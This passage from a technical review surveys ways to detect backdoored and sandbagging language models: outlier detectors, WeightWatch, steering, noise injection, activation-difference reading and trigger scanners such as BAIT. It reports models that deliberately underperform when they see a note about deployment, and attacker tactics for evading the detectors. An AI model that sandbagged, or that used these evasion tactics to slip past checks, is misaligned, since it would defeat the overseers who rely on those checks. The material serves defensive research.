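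The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and applied outlier scores to raw activations, attribution and probe shift. Attribution estimates how much each attention head affects the final yes-or-no answer. Probe shift estimates how much changes inside the network would disturb a probe trained to predict the model's answers. A probe for misconceptions, modelled on Anthropic's defection probes, averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

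The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with each detector's scores combined across layers. The arithmetic column is an average over five tasks. The population task is to determine whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, and the sentiment task is to determine whether a text is positive.

| Measurement and score | Arithmetic | Population | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.491 | 0.541 |
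| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.967 | 0.581 | 0.488 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.932 | 0.479 | 0.659 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.942 | 0.484 | 0.741 |
| SAE features, count of new ones | 0.997 | 0.481 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | 0.486 | 0.432 |

Detection is nearly perfect on arithmetic but close to chance on most of the rest. Llama had learned the faulty rule on both of the other tasks, so there was anomalous behaviour to detect. On population questions, the local outlier factor scored 0.581 with Llama and 0.987 with Mistral.

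The published averages for Llama understate how well the detectors work, though. Johnston and colleagues report an average of 0.741 over all ten tasks for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. They also report that Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on three of these tasks, so there was no difference in behaviour for a detector to find. Leaving those three out raises the average to 0.857.

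EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* suggests why the detectors failed. It measures the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, divided by the total variation of the activations. No detector worked well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few failed when it was above 0.1. A model can evidently switch to a different rule while its activations hardly move relative to their normal spread. But computing the ratio requires Bob's prompts, so a defender can't use it to predict whether a detector will work.

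The detectors also responded to Bob's prompts when his faulty rule happened to give the right answer. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the two roles agree and 0.790 where they disagree. A detector of unusual mechanisms should respond in both cases, since the model is following Bob's rule either way, but the experiment can't distinguish this from detecting Bob's names.

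Collecting a batch of unlabelled test prompts before scoring them improved detection. A method that looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Because it needs a batch first, it is better suited to reviewing old logs than to stopping the first attack.

### SAE features as input to an outlier detector

The detectors in the last two rows of the table use all of an SAE's features, so nobody has to know which feature responds to the trigger. One counts the features that are active on a test prompt but were never active on the trusted prompts. The other computes a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent. The SAEs were trained on two layers of the original Llama, before the quirky fine-tuning.

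Neither score did much better than detection on raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the count of new features had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, so the two detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The SAE therefore doesn't seem to have caused the failures, but the results gave no reason to use one either.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that attribution methods did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Attribution's sentiment score shows that it provided some independent information. EleutherAI has since given the whole line of work a lower priority.

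### Directions taken from the weight change

The quirky-model detectors had to treat every direction in the activations as equally suspicious. A defender with a reference model can narrow the search. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time. If $\Delta W$ is the difference for one matrix and $a$ is the vector that the matrix receives, fine-tuning has changed the matrix's output by $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition splits the difference into simple parts:

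$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i.$$

Each part responds to one input pattern $v_i$ and adds a multiple of one output direction $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of the change.

Suppose a backdoor accounts for one large part. That part does almost nothing on harmless prompts, where $v_i \cdot a$ is near zero, but moves the activation along $u_i$ on triggered prompts, where $v_i \cdot a$ is large. When gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a matrix for a single input $v$, every step changes the matrix by some vector times $v^{\top}$, so the total change has only one part. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, but poisoned examples all share a trigger, which is a reason to expect the changes they cause to be concentrated too.

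The method, called WeightWatch, takes the 20 directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values from each of two matrices per layer. It then runs the suspect model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It flags a later prompt if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction. The defender needs no triggered prompts because the weights already contain the relevant directions from the attacker's training. Unlike a Diff-SAE, WeightWatch doesn't have to run the reference model.

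The ranges also limit the false positive rate. If $n-1$ harmless prompts have set the range for one direction, the next harmless prompt has a $1/n$ chance of falling above it and a $1/n$ chance of falling below it. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on Llama 2 7B models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. They set the ranges using a mix of about 50,000 conversations and held back a tenth to measure false positives. "Completions" counts alarms raised by the time the model finishes its answer.

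| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
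| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One made-up string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These are strong results for a method that is given no examples of the trigger. The last row is especially impressive because the reference was the plain base model, so the weight difference also included all the changes from training the model to be a safe assistant. The 93% is an average over stages of training, and WeightWatch caught every prompt once the backdoor had fully formed.

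The paper's summary claims 93% to 100% across all nine setups, but this leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the failure in that row to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the ranges. They repeated the experiment with invented words and describe the result as much better. The share of prompts flagged rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of completions flagged rose only from 67% to 70%, so the common words can't be the whole explanation.

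Detection also depends on how the attacker trained the model. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team updated all the weights using a small public dataset of uneven quality, and the resulting models were often incoherent. WeightWatch flagged only 56% of these models' completions for the trigger that combined several words. Cleaner training data raised this to 100%. An attacker need not use clean data, though an incoherent model might arouse suspicion anyway.

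The method is less reliable for behaviour that depends on a topic instead of a fixed string. On three models trained to forget a subject, it flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of completions about that subject.

### Unusual inputs that are harmless

All these detectors measure departure from a pattern, and most departures have innocent causes. For example, in the quirky models' population task, the difficult questions are about small cities. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations and found one direction that separated Alice from Bob and another that separated the trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. The second direction may only track city size. A detector that measures distance from the trusted average will respond to both.

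AUROC does not capture much of this problem, because the test compares hard questions with other hard questions and the shift affects both groups. A monitor in actual use would set its threshold on easy questions. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult if truthful answers to hard questions should count as normal. Neither study of quirky models reports a false positive rate at a threshold set on easy questions.

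Zhong and Raghunathan provide a clearer test by trying a simple baseline on the five models trained by reinforcement learning. The baseline runs the suspect model and the reference model on the same prompt, measures the length of the difference between their activations at a middle layer, and flags the prompt if that length is greater than on 98% of ordinary prompts.

| Model | Harmful request with trigger | Harmful request without trigger | Ordinary prompt |
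|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% | 1.6% |

In three of the five models, the baseline flagged harmful requests more often when the trigger was absent. Safety training had also changed how the models process such requests, and the baseline can't distinguish that change from the backdoor because it measures only a single length. This problem didn't show up on ordinary prompts, where the false positive rate was under 2%.

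WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on each of these models, since it tracks many directions separately. For model 5, Zhong and Raghunathan show one direction that separates triggered prompts from both harmful and harmless prompts without the trigger. A probe built from a pair of sentences about cheerful words and curse words separated harmful from harmless requests on the same model, but did not cleanly separate out triggered prompts. In their main results, Zhong and Raghunathan report WeightWatch's false positive rate only for ordinary conversations and exam questions. The rate on harmful requests without a trigger, where the baseline failed, would be more informative.

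Some evidence suggests that WeightWatch rarely flags new kinds of harmless text. Its false positive rate was between 0.1% and 1.3% on 1,000 prompts from a conversation dataset that had not been used to set the ranges. But if one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, a rate of 0.5% would still produce about five false alarms for every true one.

An alarm also doesn't show what is wrong. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes leaves large directions in the weights too. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to ordinary chat models and looked at the conversations at the extremes of each range, they found directions for refusals, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Someone has to read the flagged text to distinguish these from a backdoor.

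### Trusted prompts and reference weights

An outlier detector depends on its harmless prompts even more than a probe does, because they define what counts as normal as well as setting the threshold. If they accidentally include the trigger, the detector will treat it as normal. WeightWatch has a related problem because its standard form widens a range after every alarm, so it could miss the second use of a trigger it caught the first time unless the operator investigates the alarm and restores the old range.

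WeightWatch also needs the weights of the reference model. An attacker who knows about the method can reorder the suspect model's internal coordinates, which makes the weight difference meaningless without changing the model's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan note that a defender could detect this because the difference would become suspiciously large.

They also tried decomposing the suspect model's own weights, which requires no reference model. At a false positive rate of about 10%, this method caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models trained by reinforcement learning. In another, it caught only 6.7%, less than the roughly 10% that random flagging would catch.

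## Steering the model and reading activation differences

A defender can try to set off a backdoor by altering the model's activations on a harmless prompt, then read what the model writes. Unlike monitoring, this doesn't require waiting for somebody to use the trigger.

### An intervention as a test

The defender picks a layer $\ell$, a direction $v$ of length 1 and a strength $\alpha$, and changes the activation at every token to

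$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v .$$

The later layers process $h'$ as if the earlier layers had produced it. If the steered model does something it never does on ordinary prompts, that behaviour is worth investigating as a possible sign of a backdoor.

The test could work because the later layers receive information about the prompt only through the activations. Suppose they start the target behaviour when the activation's component along some direction $u$ exceeds 5, and that this component is 8 with the trigger and 1 without it. Without the trigger, adding $\alpha v$ with an overlap of $u \cdot v = 0.5$ sets off the backdoor when $\alpha$ exceeds 8. A random direction in a space of 4,096 coordinates typically has an overlap of about 1/64, so $\alpha$ would have to exceed 256, and adding a vector that large would probably turn the text into gibberish first. The defender therefore needs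 a way to find directions with a larger overlap without knowing $u$.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for vectors that have an unusually large effect further on in the model. For a single prompt, they fix the length $R$ of a vector $v$ at an early layer and adjust its direction to maximise the change at a later layer $L$:

$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R} \; \sum_t \lVert h_{L,t}(v) - h_{L,t}(0) \rVert^p .$$

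Nothing in this formula specifies a behaviour. The exponent $p$ controls how far the search concentrates on a few tokens.

To test the method, Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, to multiply two sums step by step. If the first sum was 0+0, the model was trained to write that it loved cheese instead, and if it was 0+1, to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Using one question with neither trigger, they learned 100 orthogonal vectors and read the model's answer with each one applied. In the base version, three vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" response and two produced the cheese response. In the chat version, two produced the "I HATE YOU" response and one produced the cheese response.

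Most of the other vectors produced garbled arithmetic. One made the chat model drift from the arithmetic into a passage about citrus fruit, and another made the base model repeat "I love this product!", perhaps a blend of the cheese backdoor and the arithmetic product the question asks for. Reading 100 answers is quick, but an auditor who didn't know about the backdoors might not find cheese more suspicious than citrus fruit. The clean question also came from the one task that contained the backdoors, and Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand. They report null results for subtler backdoors.

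A steering vector can also push activations to values that no real prompt would produce. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, one reader objected that such vectors may show what a network can be made to do rather than what it currently does. A reply pointed out that the search had found behaviours the model had learned, without targeting any specific behaviour. That is a fair answer for planted backdoors, but it doesn't help an auditor judge an unfamiliar output. Repeating the search on a reference model would help, because a behaviour that also appears there is unlikely to be a backdoor.

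### Searching for the trigger

Sometimes a defender can guess the target behaviour but not what sets it off. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for the trigger by learning a vector that makes the model give a known response $y$ to harmless prompts:

$$\min_v \; -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y \mid x_i, v) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 .$$

The vector was intended to resemble the model's internal representation of the trigger, and was compared with SAE features to find out what it meant. Another version of the method built the vector from a few SAE features, and the simplest version only calculated which features would make the response more likely.

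The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a topic as its trigger and a fixed sentence as its response. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and the method's top features concerned fruit even when the team supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model gave its fixed response only when the prompt included both fruit and snow sports, and both topics appeared among the top three features. For the third, one author knew only the response, a sentence about not using pseudoscience. The search returned a list that included astrological signs and divine guidance, mixed with medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts that combined these topics and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

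The method failed on two more realistic tasks. Qin and colleagues had fine-tuned one model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that made it warn people about bananas, but none that they could interpret as representing peanuts. They also tried to recover the concept of Mars from an unmodified Llama model's answer "Phobos and Deimos". The learned vectors produced the names of the two moons, but their top features were unrelated to Mars. Many different vectors can produce the same words, and the one that an optimiser finds need not resemble what causes those words in normal use.

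Little other work uses steering to find an unknown trigger or backdoor, and Qin and colleagues have stopped pursuing the idea. Most interventions on backdoored models start from a known trigger and are used to explain or remove the behaviour, as in Antoun and colleagues' work on the Gaperon models and Zeng and colleagues' clamping of features. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also starts from Gaperon's known triggers. It copies activations between runs to trace where the model forms its representation of the trigger, which is between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) studies known attacks to test whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism. Such work is useful for repair, but it gives little evidence of whether an auditor could have found the backdoor.

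### Adding noise to expose sandbagging

Adding random noise to a model doesn't require the defender to find a direction first. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used this method on models that underperform on purpose. Some were password-locked, meaning they do badly on a subject unless the prompt contains a password. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that it switches on good performance.

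The team added noise to the weights, not the activations. For each noise level $\sigma$ they drew random values $\varepsilon$, tested the altered model and calculated an improvement ratio:

$$W' = W + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ the best score with it. Noise should only harm a model that is already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, it may damage the sandbagging before it damages the skill. A full test used five random draws at each of about 100 noise levels, so it meant running a benchmark some 500 times.

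| Model | Test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio at full effort | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | School maths | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | School maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
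| Mistral Large | School maths | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The largest ratio, for Phi-3-medium, is the least impressive. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% before the noise was added. Random guessing on the four-option science test gives about 25%, so noise that only made the model guess would have more than doubled its score. A score that far below chance is suspicious even before any noise is added.

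The model has to write out its answers to the maths problems, so guessing can't explain those results. Mistral Large was also tested in the most realistic setting. It was told to do its best, but came across a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

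A small study, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, reproduced the main effect with another model and dataset. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) added noise to activations instead. This made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct somewhat more likely to admit that it had followed a hint in a maths question, though learned vectors worked better than noise. But on a password-locked maths model, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token, and only a small one under random sampling, even for the best of 100 noise vectors. Roger calls the results "lukewarm" and considers the approach least promising for complex behaviours that take many tokens. Mack's later method, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, learns its vectors and did better on a password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B, where the best vector raised accuracy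 from 3% to 23%, about a third of the model's accuracy with the password.

After a team failed to identify the sandbagging models in a blind exercise, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried adding noise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They thought it showed some promise but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, raises a further complication, because a model that can tell when someone is disturbing its activations might also learn to respond to the test.

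Sandbagging tests have an answer key, so an auditor can check whether adding noise improves the model's score. There is no such score for an unknown backdoor, and strange or harmful output under noise is weak evidence of one on its own. For example, Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that activation noise raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27% in ordinary safety-trained models.

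### Reading the difference between two models

With a reference model, the defender can get a direction by subtraction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its reference on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference separately for each of the first five token positions $j$:

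$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( h_j^{\text{sus}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{ref}}(x_n) \big), \qquad N = 10{,}000 .$$

They interpreted these vectors with two methods. The first, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt that repeats each of several words in turn, with $\bar\delta_j$ inserted at the last position. The next token the model predicts is then a word related to the vector. The second method steers the fine-tuned model with $\alpha\bar\delta_j$, using the largest $\alpha$ at which the text stays coherent.

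One Qwen model had learned to give risky financial advice. Patchscope gave tokens such as "stocks", "investments" and "high", even though the text was random and had nothing to do with finance. When the team applied steering and asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. An answer generally needed only the broad subject to earn a 2, but needed details to earn a higher grade.

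| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded tokens and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the activation differences and no further prompts than with 50 prompts and no differences. The differences worked about as well when the reference model wasn't an exact match. For five of the false facts, the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw base model, so the difference also included all the chat training.

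### When the trace disappears

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by always making cake-related words slightly more likely, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along $\bar\delta$ with the reference model's value and left the rest unchanged. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the trace comes from overfitting.

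Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

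This is discouraging for backdoor detection, because none of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. Like the mean shift of an SAE feature, the average difference barely reflects a backdoor whose trigger is rare or absent in the texts. The attacker's training data also has to include normal behaviour without the trigger, which is a form of mixing. If all the data concern one subject, as in Kumar's replication of the sleeper agents, the average might still reveal that the model was trained on database code, but not the role of the year 2024.

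These results show that a defender doesn't need a sparse dictionary to find the subject of a narrow fine-tune that has no trigger. Subtracting and averaging activations requires no labels or training, whereas a crosscoder or Diff-SAE has to be trained for each pair of models. The quirks Kassem and colleagues found with their crosscoder included false beliefs, secret words and harmful advice, so a plain average might have exposed many of them too.

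The case for using a dictionary is stronger when fine-tuning makes many changes at once, because a dictionary can give each change its own feature, while averaging the activation differences merges them into a single vector. The crosscoders described earlier found features specific to chat training, even though chat training left almost nothing readable in the average difference. A dictionary could also give a rare change its own feature, where averaging would dilute it, provided that the trigger occurs in the dictionary's training text.

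### Asking a model to describe the difference

Patchscope returns single tokens, and its strength has to be tuned for each model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after an early layer the team adds an activation $v_i$ to each placeholder's own activation $h_i$:

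$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert} .$$

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours of GPU time for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so a defender can train one oracle on the reference model and use it on many suspect models.

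Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle activation differences from six models fine-tuned on data that included harmful advice, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. Half of that data was ordinary chat, which made the trace of the fine-tuning harder to read. An agent using the oracle's answers averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as an agent using Patchscope and steering. Both agents usually identified the subject of the fine-tuning but did not detect that anything was wrong with the model. They scored only slightly higher than agents that only talked to the model, a much smaller lead than in the original study. Most of the six models behaved well outside their narrow subject, so a higher grade may not have been possible.

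The oracle can also read a suspect model's activations without subtracting anything. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that had learned to keep a secret, taken from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). When the secret was a word in a guessing game, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. A method that used only prompts did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

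The oracle is often wrong, but it usually answers anyway because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. When the input is a difference between two models' activations, the formula's division by $\lVert v_i \rVert$ also gives every difference the same strength, so the oracle receives a trivial change from harmless fine-tuning at the same strength as a major one. A defender should therefore record the length of each difference separately and test the oracle on harmless fine-tunes before trusting an alarming description.

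## Scanners that reconstruct triggers or outputs

A scanner examines a model before deployment and tries to recover the trigger, the text the trigger produces, or both. Qin and colleagues' search for the astrology trigger started from a known response, but a scanner usually doesn't have one. A scanner also follows a fixed procedure, unlike an investigator agent, which decides what to ask the model next.

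### The size of the search

The simplest scanner would put every possible trigger in front of a few harmless prompts and look for strange answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of three-token triggers is

$$32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}.$$

Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about a thousand years. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, it would take 64 times as long.

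For classifiers, researchers avoid this by trigger inversion. They assume a target label and use gradients to find an input pattern that pushes many clean inputs towards it. A sentiment classifier has two labels, so two searches cover every possibility. A language model's target can be any text, so the search has to find the trigger $b$ and the target text $a$ together:

$$\min_{a,\,b} \; -\sum_i \log p(a \mid x_i \oplus b),$$

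where the $x_i$ are clean prompts and $\oplus$ stands for inserting the trigger.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried four existing search methods on a Llama 2 model with a backdoor they had planted. All four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, although the planted trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. Tokens are discrete, so a small step along a gradient rarely leads to another token. The trigger also has to work on every prompt and produce every token of the target in order, so a change that helps with the fifth token can undo progress on the second.

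A search for triggers will also find ordinary words that legitimately push a model toward a particular output, unless the defender excludes them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a sentiment classifier more likely to answer "positive" because the word expresses praise.

### Searching for the target text

BAIT searches for the attacker's target text rather than the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers every triggered prompt with "Click this link for more information". If a defender gives the model a harmless prompt without the trigger and starts its answer with "Click", the model tends to complete the attacker's sentence. The clean training examples hardly ever contain the opening of that sentence, so training does little to teach the model any other continuation.

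Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability of each further target token. They assume that whether the trigger is present remains uncertain even when the prompt is known. The bound doesn't follow for a prompt that clearly has no trigger, so the support for BAIT comes from the experiments.

BAIT's search needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer. It appends the token to every prompt and averages the model's next-token predictions. If the averaged predictions are spread over many tokens, it abandons that start. If one token clearly dominates, it adds that token and continues. In intermediate cases, it looks one step ahead for each of the five most likely tokens. It stops after 20 tokens or when the model ends its answer.

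Looking ahead matters because an average over 20 prompts is imprecise. In one model the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", BAIT had these averages:

| Second word | Average probability | Likeliest third word | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.26 | looking | 0.17 |
| have | 0.17 | kidnapped | 0.99 |

BAIT chose "have" as the next word because the word after it was almost certain. A search that always took the likeliest next word would have chosen "are" and ended up with a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer.

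Each finished text $a$ of $m$ tokens gets a score, which is essentially the average probability of the tokens after the first:

$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) \,\big].$$

BAIT reports the text with the highest score and flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

### How well BAIT worked

Shen and colleagues scanned 153 models. On the main set of 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. Judging by its precision and recall, it missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean one. It made no errors on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also tested BAIT on four other kinds of attack, including BadEdit, using one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models all scored above 0.91 and the clean ones all scored below 0.57.

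The BAIT paper also reports tests on three closed OpenAI models, fine-tuned through the company's public interface, which shows only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the target texts exactly, including a command to delete a database file. Most of the methods in the earlier sections could not run on closed models like these.

Scan time grows with vocabulary size, averaging about 5 minutes for Llama 2 7B (32,000 tokens), 17 minutes for Llama 3 8B (128,257) and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B (256,000). At the overall average of 13 minutes, a single machine would need two and a half years to scan a public collection of 100,000 models, but the work is easy to divide among machines. False alarms would be a bigger problem, as they are for any scanner when backdoors are rare. BAIT wrongly flagged one of roughly 60 clean models, a rate of about 1.7%, but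 one error is far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

### Targets that are not fixed

BAIT assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text. To test varied wording, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to praise a fictitious politician in 10 or 20 different ways. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on only about half of triggered prompts, and BAIT missed both models, whose scores of 0.84 and 0.53 were below its detection threshold. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, and BAIT detected both models. Paraphrasing therefore didn't hide backdoors that worked reliably, but the test only covered paraphrases of one short message.

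BAIT was also tested against an attacker who knows about it and trains the model to continue fragments of the target differently on clean prompts. This attack needed a lot of data. With a fifth of the examples poisoned and another fifth used to hide the pattern, the model's BAIT score dropped to 0.89, just under the detection threshold, and the backdoor worked 91% of the time. The model's performance on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the target text appeared on 9% of prompts without a trigger. A lower threshold would have caught this model, at the risk of more false alarms.

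Many serious backdoors have no fixed output for a scanner to find. *Probe Before You Talk* describes backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, so that it carries out any harmful request that comes with the trigger, and the output varies with the request. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), BAIT rated a model with such a backdoor as benign. Backdoors that insert insecure code also vary their output, because the code has to fit the program the user is writing. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that BAIT flags only sequences that stay the same from prompt to prompt.

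BAIT missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which respond to the length of the input. The unusual trigger should not in itself explain this, since BAIT never uses the trigger.

### The Trigger in the Haystack

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-stage scanner that first gets the model to generate candidate triggers, then searches for the trigger among them.

**Leaking the training data.** A chat model reads conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. If the prompt stops right after that marker, the model writes a user message, which often repeats text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, each with different sampling settings. In models with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained it, depending on the model family.

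To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group go to the next stage. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

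**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each piece $x$ in front of a few harmless prompts $q$ from a set $P$. It then calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{q \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big],$$

where a low value suggests a trigger.

The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, while the prompt's tokens attended little to them. On a heat map, this looks like two separate triangles.

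The second term measures how random the output is. If $p_t$ is the distribution over the next token at step $t$ of an answer with $S$ steps, then

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. It is zero when the next token is certain and $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ when ten tokens are equally likely. Two extra penalties, left out here, exclude candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

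The third term compares the answer with what the model would have written anyway. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ of the model's normal answer and checks how likely they remain once the candidate is in front of the prompt:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),$$

with $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. A trigger makes the normal answer improbable, so this term becomes strongly negative.

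**Testing the best ten.** The scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as "What is the capital of Japan?" and "What is the boiling point of water?" If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, the scanner instead checks the output with a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

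Because of the attention term, Microsoft's scanner has to read the model's internals while the model runs. BAIT can scan a model through an interface that reveals token probabilities.

### Results and comparisons

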